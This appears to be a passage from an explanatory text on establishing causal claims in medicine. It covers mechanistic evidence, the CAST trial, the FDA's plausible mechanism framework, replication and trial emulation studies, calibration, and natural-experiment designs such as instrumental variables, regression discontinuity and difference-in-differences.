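| Evidence sought | Chance of finding it if the effect is real | Chance of finding it if not | Probability of a real effect if found | Probability of a real effect if not found |
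|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story that fits current knowledge | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| One step shown by experiment | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| A complete chain | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

A story barely raises the probability, because people can find one for most false effects too. A complete chain raises it a great deal, but failing to find one lowers it only slightly, since most real effects don't have one. The fall to 0.06 when nobody can think of a story is reasonable only in a well-understood area of biology. In the 1850s many real effects had no accepted explanation, so the lack of one should have counted for much less.

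### Whether a causal claim needs both kinds of evidence

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that causal claims in medicine need both statistical and mechanistic support. In *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, Williamson (2019) states the thesis as follows. To establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish both that A and B remain correlated after accounting for potential confounders and that some mechanism explains B in terms of A and can account for the correlation.

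The thesis requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists, but not to know its details. It also applies only to establishing a claim, which means being confident enough to treat it as settled and use it as evidence for other claims. Doctors can reasonably act with less confidence if a treatment is cheap or if failing to treat would be harmful.

Williamson's main argument is that even a genuine correlation in the population might come from an unsuspected confounder. Evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude that possibility. He gives two examples from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which assesses whether exposures cause cancer. A large study found a correlation between the heaviest mobile phone use and certain cancers, and a Swedish study confirmed it. But evidence of a mechanism was weak, and IARC did not consider causation established. For aristolochic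 acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, IARC judged the human evidence "limited" in 2002. Some years later, there was little new observational evidence in humans, but the evidence of mechanisms had become strong, and IARC accepted that the acid causes cancer.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick objects that doctors accepted general anaesthesia, aspirin for pain and deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease without knowing how they worked. Williamson replies that clinical studies can themselves be evidence that a mechanism exists. If enough good studies find a large effect, and researchers can exclude bias, chance and other non-causal explanations, some mechanism must be responsible. He adds that studies rarely meet these conditions.

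This reply saves the thesis but makes it less demanding. If trials alone can establish that a mechanism exists, the thesis doesn't always require laboratory evidence. In those cases it requires little more than ruling out other explanations, a requirement Howick could accept.

Hill's example of nickel refiners in South Wales raises the same problem without a trial. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. The excess occurred only among workers in the chemical processes, and it disappeared among men who joined after changes to the refinery in 1923. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill thought the evidence proved a grave hazard. A defender of the thesis could say that the pattern of deaths within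 the refinery was itself evidence of a mechanism. Someone who counts only laboratory findings as mechanistic evidence would have to treat the case as a counterexample.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as mechanistic evidence and how much of it the thesis requires. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, distinguishes several versions of the thesis on these grounds and concludes that two weaker versions are worth supporting but the stronger ones are not.

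Williamson also has a practical disagreement with evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks evidence by study design. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts "mechanism-based reasoning" at the bottom of its ranking, which he thinks is wrong. He cites a tongue-in-cheek randomised trial from 2001, in which someone prayed in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The prayer group had shorter stays. A ranking that always puts trials above mechanisms gives no reason to reject this result, yet almost everyone would reject it, because nothing known to science lets a prayer change the past.

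### A mechanism that misled: the CAST trial

Howick also points to treatments that doctors adopted because of a convincing mechanism but that turned out not to work. Williamson answers that such cases support the thesis, which requires evidence of a correlation as well as a mechanism. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that even a very plausible mechanism can lead to the wrong conclusion.

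After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. People with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, reports that 27 centres began randomising patients in June 1987. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), eligible patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They first took the drugs openly, and the investigators randomised those who responded. After that, neither these patients nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug and who was taking placebo.

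In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reproduces the abstract of the final results. The trial compared 432 patients on encainide with 425 on its placebo, and 323 on flecainide with 318 on its placebo, over a mean follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
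|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators continued to compare moricizine with placebo, but stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, as doctors expected, and the investigators had confirmed this in the patients they randomised. But nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths. If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have had no effect on deaths. Since deaths increased, the drugs must have done harm in some other way, and in 1991 the investigators still did not know how. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about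 equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning of the harm.

### What makes mechanistic evidence strong

Mechanistic evidence is more convincing when researchers predicted the effect from the mechanism before seeing the data. Höfler credits this point to the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth and calls it extremely important. The order matters because researchers can make an explanation written afterwards fit almost any result, which is also the reason to plan a triangulation study in advance.

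Evidence from humans is generally better than evidence from animals or cells. Williamson lists laboratory experiments, medical imaging, autopsies, clinical studies, animal experiments and computer simulations among the sources of mechanistic evidence. An autopsy can show what happened in a patient's body, whereas an animal experiment supports a claim about humans by analogy, and the arsenic example shows that the analogy can fail.

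The dose also has to be relevant. A compound may kill cancer cells in a dish at a concentration that no patient could safely reach, and an effect at a high dose may not occur at a low one. The length of exposure matters too, since a change seen after an hour may disappear once the body adjusts.

Finally, researchers need some assurance that no strong pathway produces the opposite effect. *Protocol*, a plan for a systematic review of face masks, describes how Hill handled this problem in the first modern randomised trial, which tested streptomycin for tuberculosis. The results were positive, but Hill did not think they established that the drug was effective, because bacteria can become resistant to it.

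A mechanism with more steps is also more likely to be wrong somewhere. If a mechanism has five steps and each has an independent 90% chance of working as described, the chance that all five do is only 59%. The case for a device that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are too immature to do so is stronger partly because its mechanism has few steps. Williamson reports that observational studies suggested the device raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. He agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that this evidence was good enough without the randomised trials that followed, in which babies in the control groups died, though he accepts that the trials increased certainty.

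In CAST, the mechanism had much of this support. Doctors had predicted the benefit, and the investigators had seen extra heartbeats decrease in the same patients at the doses they were taking. The problem was the opposing pathway, which is usually the hardest to exclude because nobody has a full list of what a drug does in the body. Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol also had a plausible mechanism, but they later proved disappointing. Measuring deaths, or whatever outcome matters to patients, captures the combined effect of all the pathways, including unknown ones.

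### When the cause is a known genetic fault

Evidence about mechanism can carry more weight if scientists already know what causes the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is trying to apply this idea to treatments for very few patients, or even one. AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025) describes the case FDA officials used to introduce this approach. A newborn with a deficiency of the enzyme carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 received a gene-editing treatment made for that child alone. No one could run a conventional randomised trial of such a treatment.

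In February 2026 the agency published a draft "plausible mechanism framework". The notice announcing it, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), says that it applies when only a limited number of patients can provide clinical evidence. The draft mainly discusses genome editing and RNA-based therapies. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it keeps five conditions from an article that FDA officials published in November 2025:

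1. The developer identifies the specific abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The therapy acts on that abnormality or on the biological process close to it.
3. Researchers know how the disease progresses without treatment.
4. Tests confirm that the therapy successfully altered its target.
5. Patients' health or the course of their disease improves.

Under the framework, a mechanism therefore can't replace clinical results, and the legal standard for approval stays the same. But the first study in humans can be the main evidence. Where doctors can predict the untreated course of the disease, each patient's condition before treatment may serve as the comparison.

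A known genetic cause makes it easier to judge whether a therapy works. People born with the fault develop the disease, so researchers already have evidence linking the target to the clinical outcome, a link that was missing in CAST. A laboratory test can often show whether the therapy has corrected the fault. If untreated patients never improve, a clear improvement after treatment is hard to attribute to chance. In CAST, by contrast, more than 90% of patients in both groups survived, so one patient's survival could not show whether the drug had helped.

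Common diseases vary widely between patients and usually have many causes, each with a small effect. Correcting one cause may change little, and patients may improve without treatment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA's New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway” and Other Initiatives To Expedite Approval* (2025), the original proposal for the pathway excluded diseases defined by a collection of clinical findings or by dozens of unclear genetic associations. Even for single-gene diseases, correction may come too late to reverse the damage, and gene editing may alter DNA elsewhere.

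The condition about untreated disease may be difficult to meet. In *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects it to exclude many rare diseases until researchers have studied their course better. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026) pointed out in comments to the agency that the draft does not address using data on patients receiving standard care, and asked for the data to be contemporary. If ordinary care has improved since researchers recorded the untreated cases, a new therapy will look better than it is.

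Opinions also differ on how widely the framework should apply. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said it could apply even to common diseases that meet the conditions. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), support it for treatments designed for one or a few patients, but warn that extending it further could inappropriately lower the agency's standards. Their concern is well founded for most common diseases, where randomised trials are usually feasible and the reasons for trusting the mechanism rarely hold. FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), another draft, issued in October, covers applications for approval of individualised gene-editing products and their management after approval. Neither draft is binding.

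## Replication, and comparison with randomised trials

Researchers can also check a causal claim by repeating the study. How much this adds depends on what changes the second time, because a repeat can't reveal errors that it shares with the original.

### What a repeat can rule out

Reproduction means repeating the same analysis on the same data. In its strictest form, someone reruns the original code on the original files and should get exactly the same numbers. This rerun will repeat any error in the code, such as putting patients in the wrong treatment group. If a second team instead writes its own code from the published description, it may find such an error or discover that the description is too vague to follow.

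Replicating a study with new data from similar patients can reduce random error but does not remove a bias built into the design. To test whether a particular confounder explains a result, researchers need a population in which that confounder works differently.

| What the second team does | What it can rule out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the original data | Misreported results | Coding errors, chance, confounding |
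| Writes new code for the original data | Coding errors | Chance, confounding |
| Studies similar patients in new data | Chance | Confounding |
| Studies people whose confounding differs | The confounder that differs | Confounders common to both populations |

### Reproducing 150 published studies

*Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2022) describes the REPEAT project's attempt to reproduce 150 published studies. The original studies used American insurance claims or British primary care records. The REPEAT teams obtained the same databases and wrote their own programs from the published methods, without looking at the results. Where a paper left out a detail, they made an informed assumption.

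Most results were close to the originals. Across the 118 studies that compared treatments, the median ratio of the original effect estimate (such as a hazard ratio) to the reproduced one was 1.0. Half the ratios lay between 0.9 and 1.1, and the full range was 0.3 to 2.1. In 18% of studies, the two estimates fell on opposite sides of no effect. In 16%, one version had a p-value of 0.01 or less and the other had a p-value above 0.05. The reproduced estimate was closer to no effect about half the time, so the originals were not systematically exaggerated. But the original and reproduced analyses were meant to use the same patients, so these differences are not ordinary sampling error, and published confidence intervals do not account for them.

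Incomplete reporting was a major cause. Of 250 papers the teams checked for clarity, only three gave enough detail that a reader would not have to make assumptions in any main category. Most (89%) explained how patients' study entry dates were chosen. Where the length of drug exposure mattered, at most 55% explained how it was calculated. That calculation involves deciding, for example, how to handle early refills and how long a patient still counts as exposed after the pills run out.

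Small omissions could matter a lot. One breast cancer study reported that 97% of patients scored zero on a "modified" index of other illnesses. The REPEAT team used the standard index, which counts cancer, and only 12% scored zero. Removing cancer from the index raised this to 74%, so the original investigators must have changed something else as well. According to the text of an atrial fibrillation study, only a patient's primary hospital diagnosis counted as an outcome, but the method it cited used any diagnosis. The original hazard ratio was 0.6 times the reproduced one under the first definition and 1.4 times under the second.

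The data can also change after publication. When the team repeated a study of benzodiazepines and death, the death rate was 13 to 16 per 100 person-years higher than in the original. The data supplier had since added older, sicker patients and more death records to the data for past years. Papers rarely identify the version of the data they used. When the team contacted 150 authors, about half replied, and 26 either gave helpful clarification or were comfortable with the team's assumptions.

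Close reproduction does not make a study valid. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues reproduced some badly designed studies very closely, because the papers described their flawed methods clearly.

### Vitamin E: two cohorts with the same wrong answer

In 1993 two large American cohort studies suggested that vitamin E protects the heart. Among about 87,000 female nurses, the relative risk of coronary disease was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.87) for the fifth with the highest intake compared with the fifth with the lowest. Among about 40,000 male health professionals, the relative risk for those with the highest intake was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.83).

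Chance was not a credible explanation. If vitamin E did nothing and neither study were biased, the probability of two apparent benefits this large would be less than one in a million. A benefit was also biologically plausible, because vitamin E is an antioxidant and oxidised LDL cholesterol contributes to plaque build-up in arteries.

Randomised trials then found no benefit. A 2004 meta-analysis of seven trials gave an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.94 to 1.03) for major cardiovascular events. The length of the trials is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both cohorts had reported lower risk among people who had taken supplements for as little as two years, and most of the trials lasted longer than that.

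Davey Smith uses this case in *Triangulation and Mendelian randomization* to show how social confounding can mislead. He cites a study of British women that related vitamin E levels to social class in childhood and adulthood, access to a car, reliance on the state pension, smoking, exercise, obesity and height, which partly reflects childhood nutrition. The American investigators adjusted for smoking and other adult risk factors, but a questionnaire about adult habits can't measure a lifetime of advantage. Both cohorts consisted of health professionals who chose how much vitamin E to take, and overlapping teams studied them with similar questionnaires. The second cohort therefore helped rule out chance but did little to rule out confounding.

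### Breastfeeding in Britain and Brazil

A replication is more informative if the suspected confounder is absent from the new population. As described earlier, breastfeeding was associated with lower body mass index in Britain, where affluent mothers breastfeed more, but not in several poorer countries. In 2011 Brion and colleagues made a similar comparison using more outcomes. They studied children in and around Bristol, England, and in Pelotas, Brazil, where breastfeeding had little connection with family wealth or education.

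| Outcome in breastfed children | Britain | Pelotas, Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Lower | Little or no difference |
| Blood pressure | Lower | Little or no difference |
| IQ | Higher | Higher |

Social advantage is a good explanation for the first two British associations, which largely disappeared in Brazil, but not for the difference in IQ, which remained. The randomised trial of breastfeeding promotion in Belarus fits this pattern. It found no effect on body mass index, but children in the promotion group scored higher on verbal tests at age 6.5. The paediatricians who gave the tests knew which group each child was in, which weakens the verbal result.

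The comparison rules out only confounders that differ between the two places. If more intelligent mothers are more likely to breastfeed in both countries, their children could have higher IQs in both even if breastfeeding had no effect. An association could also disappear in one place because the effect itself differs there. If babies who were not breastfed drank formula in one country and cow's milk in the other, the two studies would be comparing breastfeeding with different alternatives.

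### Testing observational methods against known answers

Where a good randomised trial exists, researchers can use benchmarking to check whether an observational study would have reached the same result. The best-known example is RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang and Schneeweiss reported results for 32 drug trials, of which 30 were complete and two were still running at the time of the analysis.

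For each trial, the team translated the eligibility rules, treatments and outcome into definitions it could apply to three American claims databases. It compared people starting one drug with people starting another, using propensity scores to match them on more than 100 characteristics. Claims contain no placebo users, so for placebo-controlled trials the team compared people starting the trial drug with people starting a different drug that it expected not to affect the outcome. It checked patient numbers and the balance between groups before looking at outcomes by treatment, and registered each protocol publicly before the main analysis.

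The team had chosen three tests of agreement in advance:

- **Statistical significance.** The two estimates and their confidence intervals fall on the same side of no effect. The team counted partial agreement if a trial aimed only to show that a drug was not much worse than another, and the emulation met that standard but also suggested the drug was better.
- **Estimate.** The emulation's estimate falls within the trial's 95% confidence interval.
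- **Standardised difference.** The gap between the estimates is no larger than random error would usually produce. The team divided the difference in log hazard ratios by its standard error, and required a result between −1.96 and 1.96.

They also calculated the correlation between the trial and emulation results. After seeing the results, they divided the pairs into 16 in which the emulation closely copied the trial's design and 16 in which it did not.

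| Measure | All 32 | Closer emulations | Less close emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Statistical significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference | 75% | 88% | 69% |

In some cases, adjustment removed a large bias. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.87. The unadjusted claims data gave 0.57, and matching raised this to 0.82.

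The measures can also indicate agreement when the emulation and the trial support different conclusions. For TECOS, another diabetes trial, the emulation gave 0.89 (0.86 to 0.91) and the trial gave 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09). This pair passed the estimate and standardised difference tests, but a reader would conclude from the emulation, and not from the trial, that the drug protects the heart. The correlation depends heavily on a few trials with unusual results. Removing one or two possible outliers gave values between 0.44 and 0.86.

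### Why emulations and trials disagree

Some emulations failed because they estimated a different effect from the one the trial measured. In several trials of inhalers for chronic lung disease, patients had to stop their usual medication at randomisation, which can cause a temporary worsening. Doctors rarely stop medication this way in ordinary practice. In IMPACT, one of these trials, the hazard ratio was 0.85, compared with 1.13 in the emulation, and both confidence intervals excluded 1. The claims data could not show what would happen to patients under the trial's rules, so the results may disagree largely because the two studies estimated different effects.

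In other cases, confounding is a more likely cause of the disagreement. SAVOR-TIMI compared a newer diabetes drug with placebo and found a hazard ratio of 1.00. The emulation compared the drug with a much cheaper, older class of drugs instead of placebo and found 0.81. Richer patients may be more likely to get the expensive drug and less likely to have heart attacks, and claims data contain little information about wealth.

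A trial's result can also be misleading by chance. Two trials of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, EINSTEIN DVT and EINSTEIN PE, had nearly identical designs but gave hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, with wide intervals. Their emulations gave 0.75 and 0.67. The EINSTEIN PE emulation failed the estimate and standardised difference tests, although its result was close to that of the EINSTEIN DVT trial.

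In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard and colleagues reanalysed 29 of the pairs. Three features accounted for much of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital, where claims don't record drug use; stopping existing medication at randomisation; and effects that took a long time to appear. Delayed effects are a problem because patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug sooner than trial participants do.

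Researchers with individual patient data from both studies may be able to learn more about the cause of a gap by checking which kinds of patients show the largest bias, as Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) propose in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*. If an unmeasured confounder is responsible, the bias should be largest where recorded characteristics predict both treatment and outcome poorly, because the missing factor has most influence there. If selection into the study is responsible, the bias should be largest where selection and outcome are hard to predict. This reasoning depends on assumptions about how the missing factor operates, so it can suggest the cause but not prove it.

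### Whether the results apply to other studies

Wang and Schneeweiss describe their trials as "highly selected". They chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders they could measure in claims, and for which there were enough patients. Twenty-one compared the drug with another active treatment, which usually reduces confounding, as in the comparison of two Covid-19 vaccines described earlier. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence about studies of exposures such as alcohol, which has no similar alternative to compare it with.

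A speaker at a Duke-Margolis (2022) event also objected that emulating a hypothetical trial is a fundamentally different task from copying a real one. A real trial supplies a finished protocol. Without one, investigators have to choose the comparison, eligibility rules and outcome themselves, and they have no trial result to check those choices against.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later covered a wider range of studies. It included 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 papers, mostly about drugs but with some on surgery and medical devices. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 closer emulations. On average, the emulation's effect ratio was 0.97 times the trial's (0.92 to 1.03), and leaving out the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs did not change this figure.

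An average close to 1 suggests little bias in one direction, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In 18 of the 106 pairs, the emulation's ratio was less than 0.70 times or more than 1.43 times the trial's. Ordinary observational studies show a similar pattern. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which examined 29 reviews, found a median ratio of 0.92, but 17.6% of comparisons had significantly different results in opposite directions.

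Knowing the trial result in advance could also make emulations look better than they are. Investigators might, even unintentionally, favour design choices that bring their result closer to the trial's, or leave a failed emulation unpublished. Only 17 of the 49 papers in the 2026 review had a publicly accessible protocol or registration. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues, in which 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overstated survival benefits. Those studies did not explicitly emulate trials, however, so weaker designs may explain part of the difference.

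### Predicting trials before they finish

The RCT-DUPLICATE team addressed the problem of hindsight by predicting the results of seven ongoing trials. Duke-Margolis' *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) gives results for six. The seventh, which compares anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation, was still running in April 2026.

| Trial | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted | Trial result |
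|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.92 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05) | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.70 | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93) | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) |
| SOUL | 0.54 | 0.85 (0.73 to 1.00) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) |
| SEPRA | 1.49 | 1.30 (1.16 to 1.44) | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) |
| GRADE | 0.97 | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.17) | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.79 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) |

Four of the six predictions fell within the trial's confidence interval, but some of these matches are more impressive than others. SOUL tested whether a semaglutide pill prevents heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in people with diabetes. The unadjusted estimate was a 46% reduction, adjustment brought it to 15%, and the trial found 14%. In CAROLINA, the unadjusted estimate was already close to the trial result, so the match is weak evidence of how well adjustment works. PRONOUNCE stopped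 early, and its interval is so wide that almost any prediction would have fallen inside it.

The prediction for GRADE missed a clear benefit, but the team had already rated that trial as a poor candidate for close emulation. COBRRA-VTE is more worrying because the team had rated its emulation as close. The prediction favoured the right drug but substantially understated the difference.

Results also depend on the quality of the database. At the webinar, the team showed three attempts to emulate FLAURA, a lung cancer trial with a hazard ratio of 0.80. The attempts gave hazard ratios of 0.78, 0.97 and 2.93. The team blamed the failures on problems including small numbers, remaining imbalance between the groups and immortal time bias. Weberpals, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Comparative Oncology Trials With Real-World Evidence Studies (ENCORE)*, describe a process for extending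 trial emulation to cancer data.

### Using a known error to calibrate a new estimate

Benchmarking is most useful when it helps answer a question that no trial has addressed. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* gives the example of investigators who compared two types of blood pressure drug. They first reproduced trial findings in patients with moderate kidney disease, then applied the same methods to patients with advanced disease, the group they were interested in.

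Wang, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark, Expand, and Calibration (BenchExCal) Trial Emulation Approach*, turn this idea into a formal procedure meant to help regulators decide whether an approved drug also works for a new condition or group of patients. First, investigators emulate a completed trial of the drug and measure how far their result differs from the trial's. Next, they study the new question using the same data and methods, as far as possible. Finally, they use the difference from the first step to calibrate the new result.

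Let θ₁ be the true effect in the first question, as a log hazard ratio, and θ₁* the value that the database study is really estimating. The divergence is

ξ₁ = θ₁* − θ₁

It includes confounding, errors in measuring outcomes and differences between trial participants and ordinary patients. The same equation applies to the second question, but without a trial nobody can observe ξ₂. Investigators estimate it from the first divergence, scaled by the standard errors (SE) of the two database studies:

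ξ₂ ≈ ξ₁ × (SE of second database study ÷ SE of first)

Published RCT-DUPLICATE figures illustrate the calculation. RECORD1 tested rivaroxaban for preventing blood clots after hip replacement. The trial gave a hazard ratio of 0.25 and the emulation gave 0.17, so ξ₁ = ln 0.17 − ln 0.25 = −0.39. Suppose investigators want to know whether rivaroxaban also prevents further clots in people who have already had one. The emulation of EINSTEIN DVT, which addressed this question, gave a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.62 to 0.90). Its standard error is about 0.35 times that of the RECORD1 emulation, so the estimated ξ₂ is −0.135. Subtracting this from ln 0.75 gives a calibrated hazard ratio of 0.86. Allowing for uncertainty in the RECORD1 comparison widens the interval to 0.61 to 1.20, and the apparent benefit is no longer statistically significant.

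A trial exists in this case, with a hazard ratio of 0.68 (0.44 to 1.04). Calibration moved the estimate away from that figure, although the trial is too imprecise to show which estimate is better. The original gap in RECORD1 was also small enough to be due to chance, so calibration may have corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

The scaling is also questionable, because confounding does not shrink as a database grows, yet this formula makes the correction smaller when the second study is more precise. Without the scaling, the calibrated hazard ratio would be 1.10, which points towards harm.

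The method requires the scaled divergence to be similar in both questions. The presentation at the Duke-Margolis webinar called this an "untestable assumption", because testing it would require the missing second trial. The assumption is more plausible when the two questions differ little. One step in the planned evaluation of the method goes from hip to knee replacement with the same drugs and outcome, and the reasons for prescribing are probably much the same. Another goes from preventing clots after surgery to treating people with a previous clot, which changes both the patients and the comparison drug. Habibdoust and Song (2025), in *TrialCalibre*, propose using AI agents to run the whole procedure, but the agents would still have to judge whether the divergence is similar in both questions.

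Wang, Russo and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a sensitivity analysis and report the uncalibrated estimate alongside it. They also recommend calculating how large the second divergence would have to be to change a regulator's decision. If it would have to be several times larger than the one measured against the completed trial, the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were substantially wrong. If a divergence of the same size would reverse the decision, the benchmark gives little reason to skip a second trial.

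## Natural experiments from rules, places and families

When there is no randomised trial to compare a study with, researchers can look for a natural experiment, a situation in which a rule, an event or an accident of birth changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. A health service might offer a drug only to people born after a certain date, or one region might fund a treatment a year before its neighbour. Investigators then don't need to measure every difference between treated and untreated patients, but they do need to defend some assumptions about how the rule worked.

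### Instruments and the ratio they give

Many natural experiments supply an instrument, which is a variable that meets three conditions:

1. It changes the exposure.
2. It is unrelated to the confounders.
3. It affects the outcome only through the exposure.

Investigators can check the first condition by comparing uptake, and can partly check the second by comparing recorded characteristics. The third condition often fails, and investigators must judge it mostly by argument. For example, researchers have used floods, storms and earthquakes to study how stress in pregnancy affects children. Lund, Hannigan and colleagues (2025), in *Prenatal maternal stress*, point out that such events involve much more than stress. A pregnant woman may also lose her home or her antenatal care in a flood, and either loss might affect the child.

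Suppose that a rule offers a drug to people born after a certain date, and that the three conditions hold. Among people the rule covers, 60% take the drug and 10% die within five years. Among people it doesn't cover, 10% take the drug and 12% die. The rule has lowered the risk of death by 2 percentage points, but it changed treatment for only half the people. To find the effect of the drug itself, divide one difference by the other:

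effect of treatment = (10% − 12%) ÷ (60% − 10%) = −2 points ÷ 0.5 = −4 points

This is the Wald ratio, named after the statistician Abraham Wald. The division works because the rule can't change the risk of people who would do the same thing with or without it. The next table shows one set of invented figures that would produce these results.

| What people would do | Number per 1,000 | Deaths without the rule | Deaths with the rule |
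|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug either way | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Go without it either way | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Take it only if the rule covers them | 500 | 60 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 | 100 |

All 20 avoided deaths are among the 500 people whose treatment the rule changed. Their risk fell from 12% to 8%, which is the 4-point reduction. If an analyst ignored the rule and compared treated with untreated people, the drug would wrongly appear harmful. Among those the rule doesn't cover, 20 of the 100 who take the drug die (20%), compared with 100 of the 900 who don't take it (11%).

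The ratio applies only to those 500 people, whom statisticians call compliers. The 100 who take the drug regardless may be sicker, and the drug may affect them differently or not at all. The data can't show its effect on them, because the rule never changed whether they took it. Nobody can identify individual compliers either, since each person is observed only with the rule or only without it. As García Meixide and Ríos Insua note, two valid instruments can give different answers simply because they change treatment for different people.

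The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the rule encourages, such as refusing a drug because the government has recommended it.

Dividing by the change in uptake magnifies errors. If the rule also lowered everyone's risk by half a point in another way, perhaps because the invitation prompted a visit to the doctor, the estimate would be wrong by 1 point (0.5 ÷ 0.5). If the rule had raised uptake by only 5 percentage points, the same flaw would make the estimate wrong by 10 points. The division also magnifies random error. With 1,000 people on each side of the rule, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly a 9.5-point reduction to a 1.5-point increase. Narrowing it to a reduction of between 2.3 and 5.7 points would take about 10,000 people on each side.

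### Cutoffs: regression discontinuity

Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for anyone whose systolic blood pressure is 140 or higher. Patients at 139 and 141 are nearly alike, but many more of those at 141 will get the drug. In a regression discontinuity analysis, the investigator fits one line to the risk of stroke below the cutoff and another above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. If the cutoff changes treatment for only some patients, dividing the jump in risk by the jump in uptake gives the Wald ratio, which estimates the drug's effect among compliers near 140.

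The design requires only that, without the guideline, stroke risk would have changed smoothly as blood pressure passed 140 mmHg. The higher stroke risk that comes with higher blood pressure therefore does not invalidate the comparison.

It is useful to count the patients on each side of the cutoff, because a doctor who is worried about someone might record a blood pressure reading of 138 as 140 so that the patient qualifies. That would leave too few patients just below the cutoff and too many just above it, and the patients moved would be the ones the doctor was worried about. Age, sex and earlier illnesses shouldn't change abruptly at the cutoff either. The Welsh shingles vaccination programme is appealing partly because date of birth decided who was eligible, and dates of birth are much harder to adjust than blood pressure readings.

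The design also fails when something else changes at the same point. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public insurance scheme, at 65, and many retire at around that age, so a jump in health at 65 could come from either. Fitting a straight line to a risk that curves can also mislead, because the bend can look like a jump. Using only patients very close to the cutoff reduces this problem but leaves fewer patients to study. Even a sound result applies to people near the cutoff of 140 and may be a poor guide to treating someone at 180.

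### Changes over time: difference-in-differences

Sometimes one region adopts a policy and another doesn't. Suppose the death rate after a heart attack falls from 12% to 9% in a region that introduces a new treatment, and from 10% to 9% in a neighbouring region that doesn't. The first region improved by 3 percentage points, but the second improved by 1 without the treatment. The difference-in-differences estimate of the treatment's effect is the remaining 2 points.

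The regions can start with different risks, but they must have parallel trends, meaning that without the policy, risk in both would have changed by the same amount. Investigators usually check whether the regions had similar trends in earlier years. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel, particularly if the first region adopted the policy because it had just had an unusually bad year, since its death rate would probably have fallen anyway.

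Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If risk in the comparison region falls from 10% to 8%, a region that started at 20% should have reached 18% without the policy if regions improve by the same number of percentage points, but 16% if they improve by the same proportion. An analyst who picks the wrong scale could overestimate the policy's effect by 2 percentage points.

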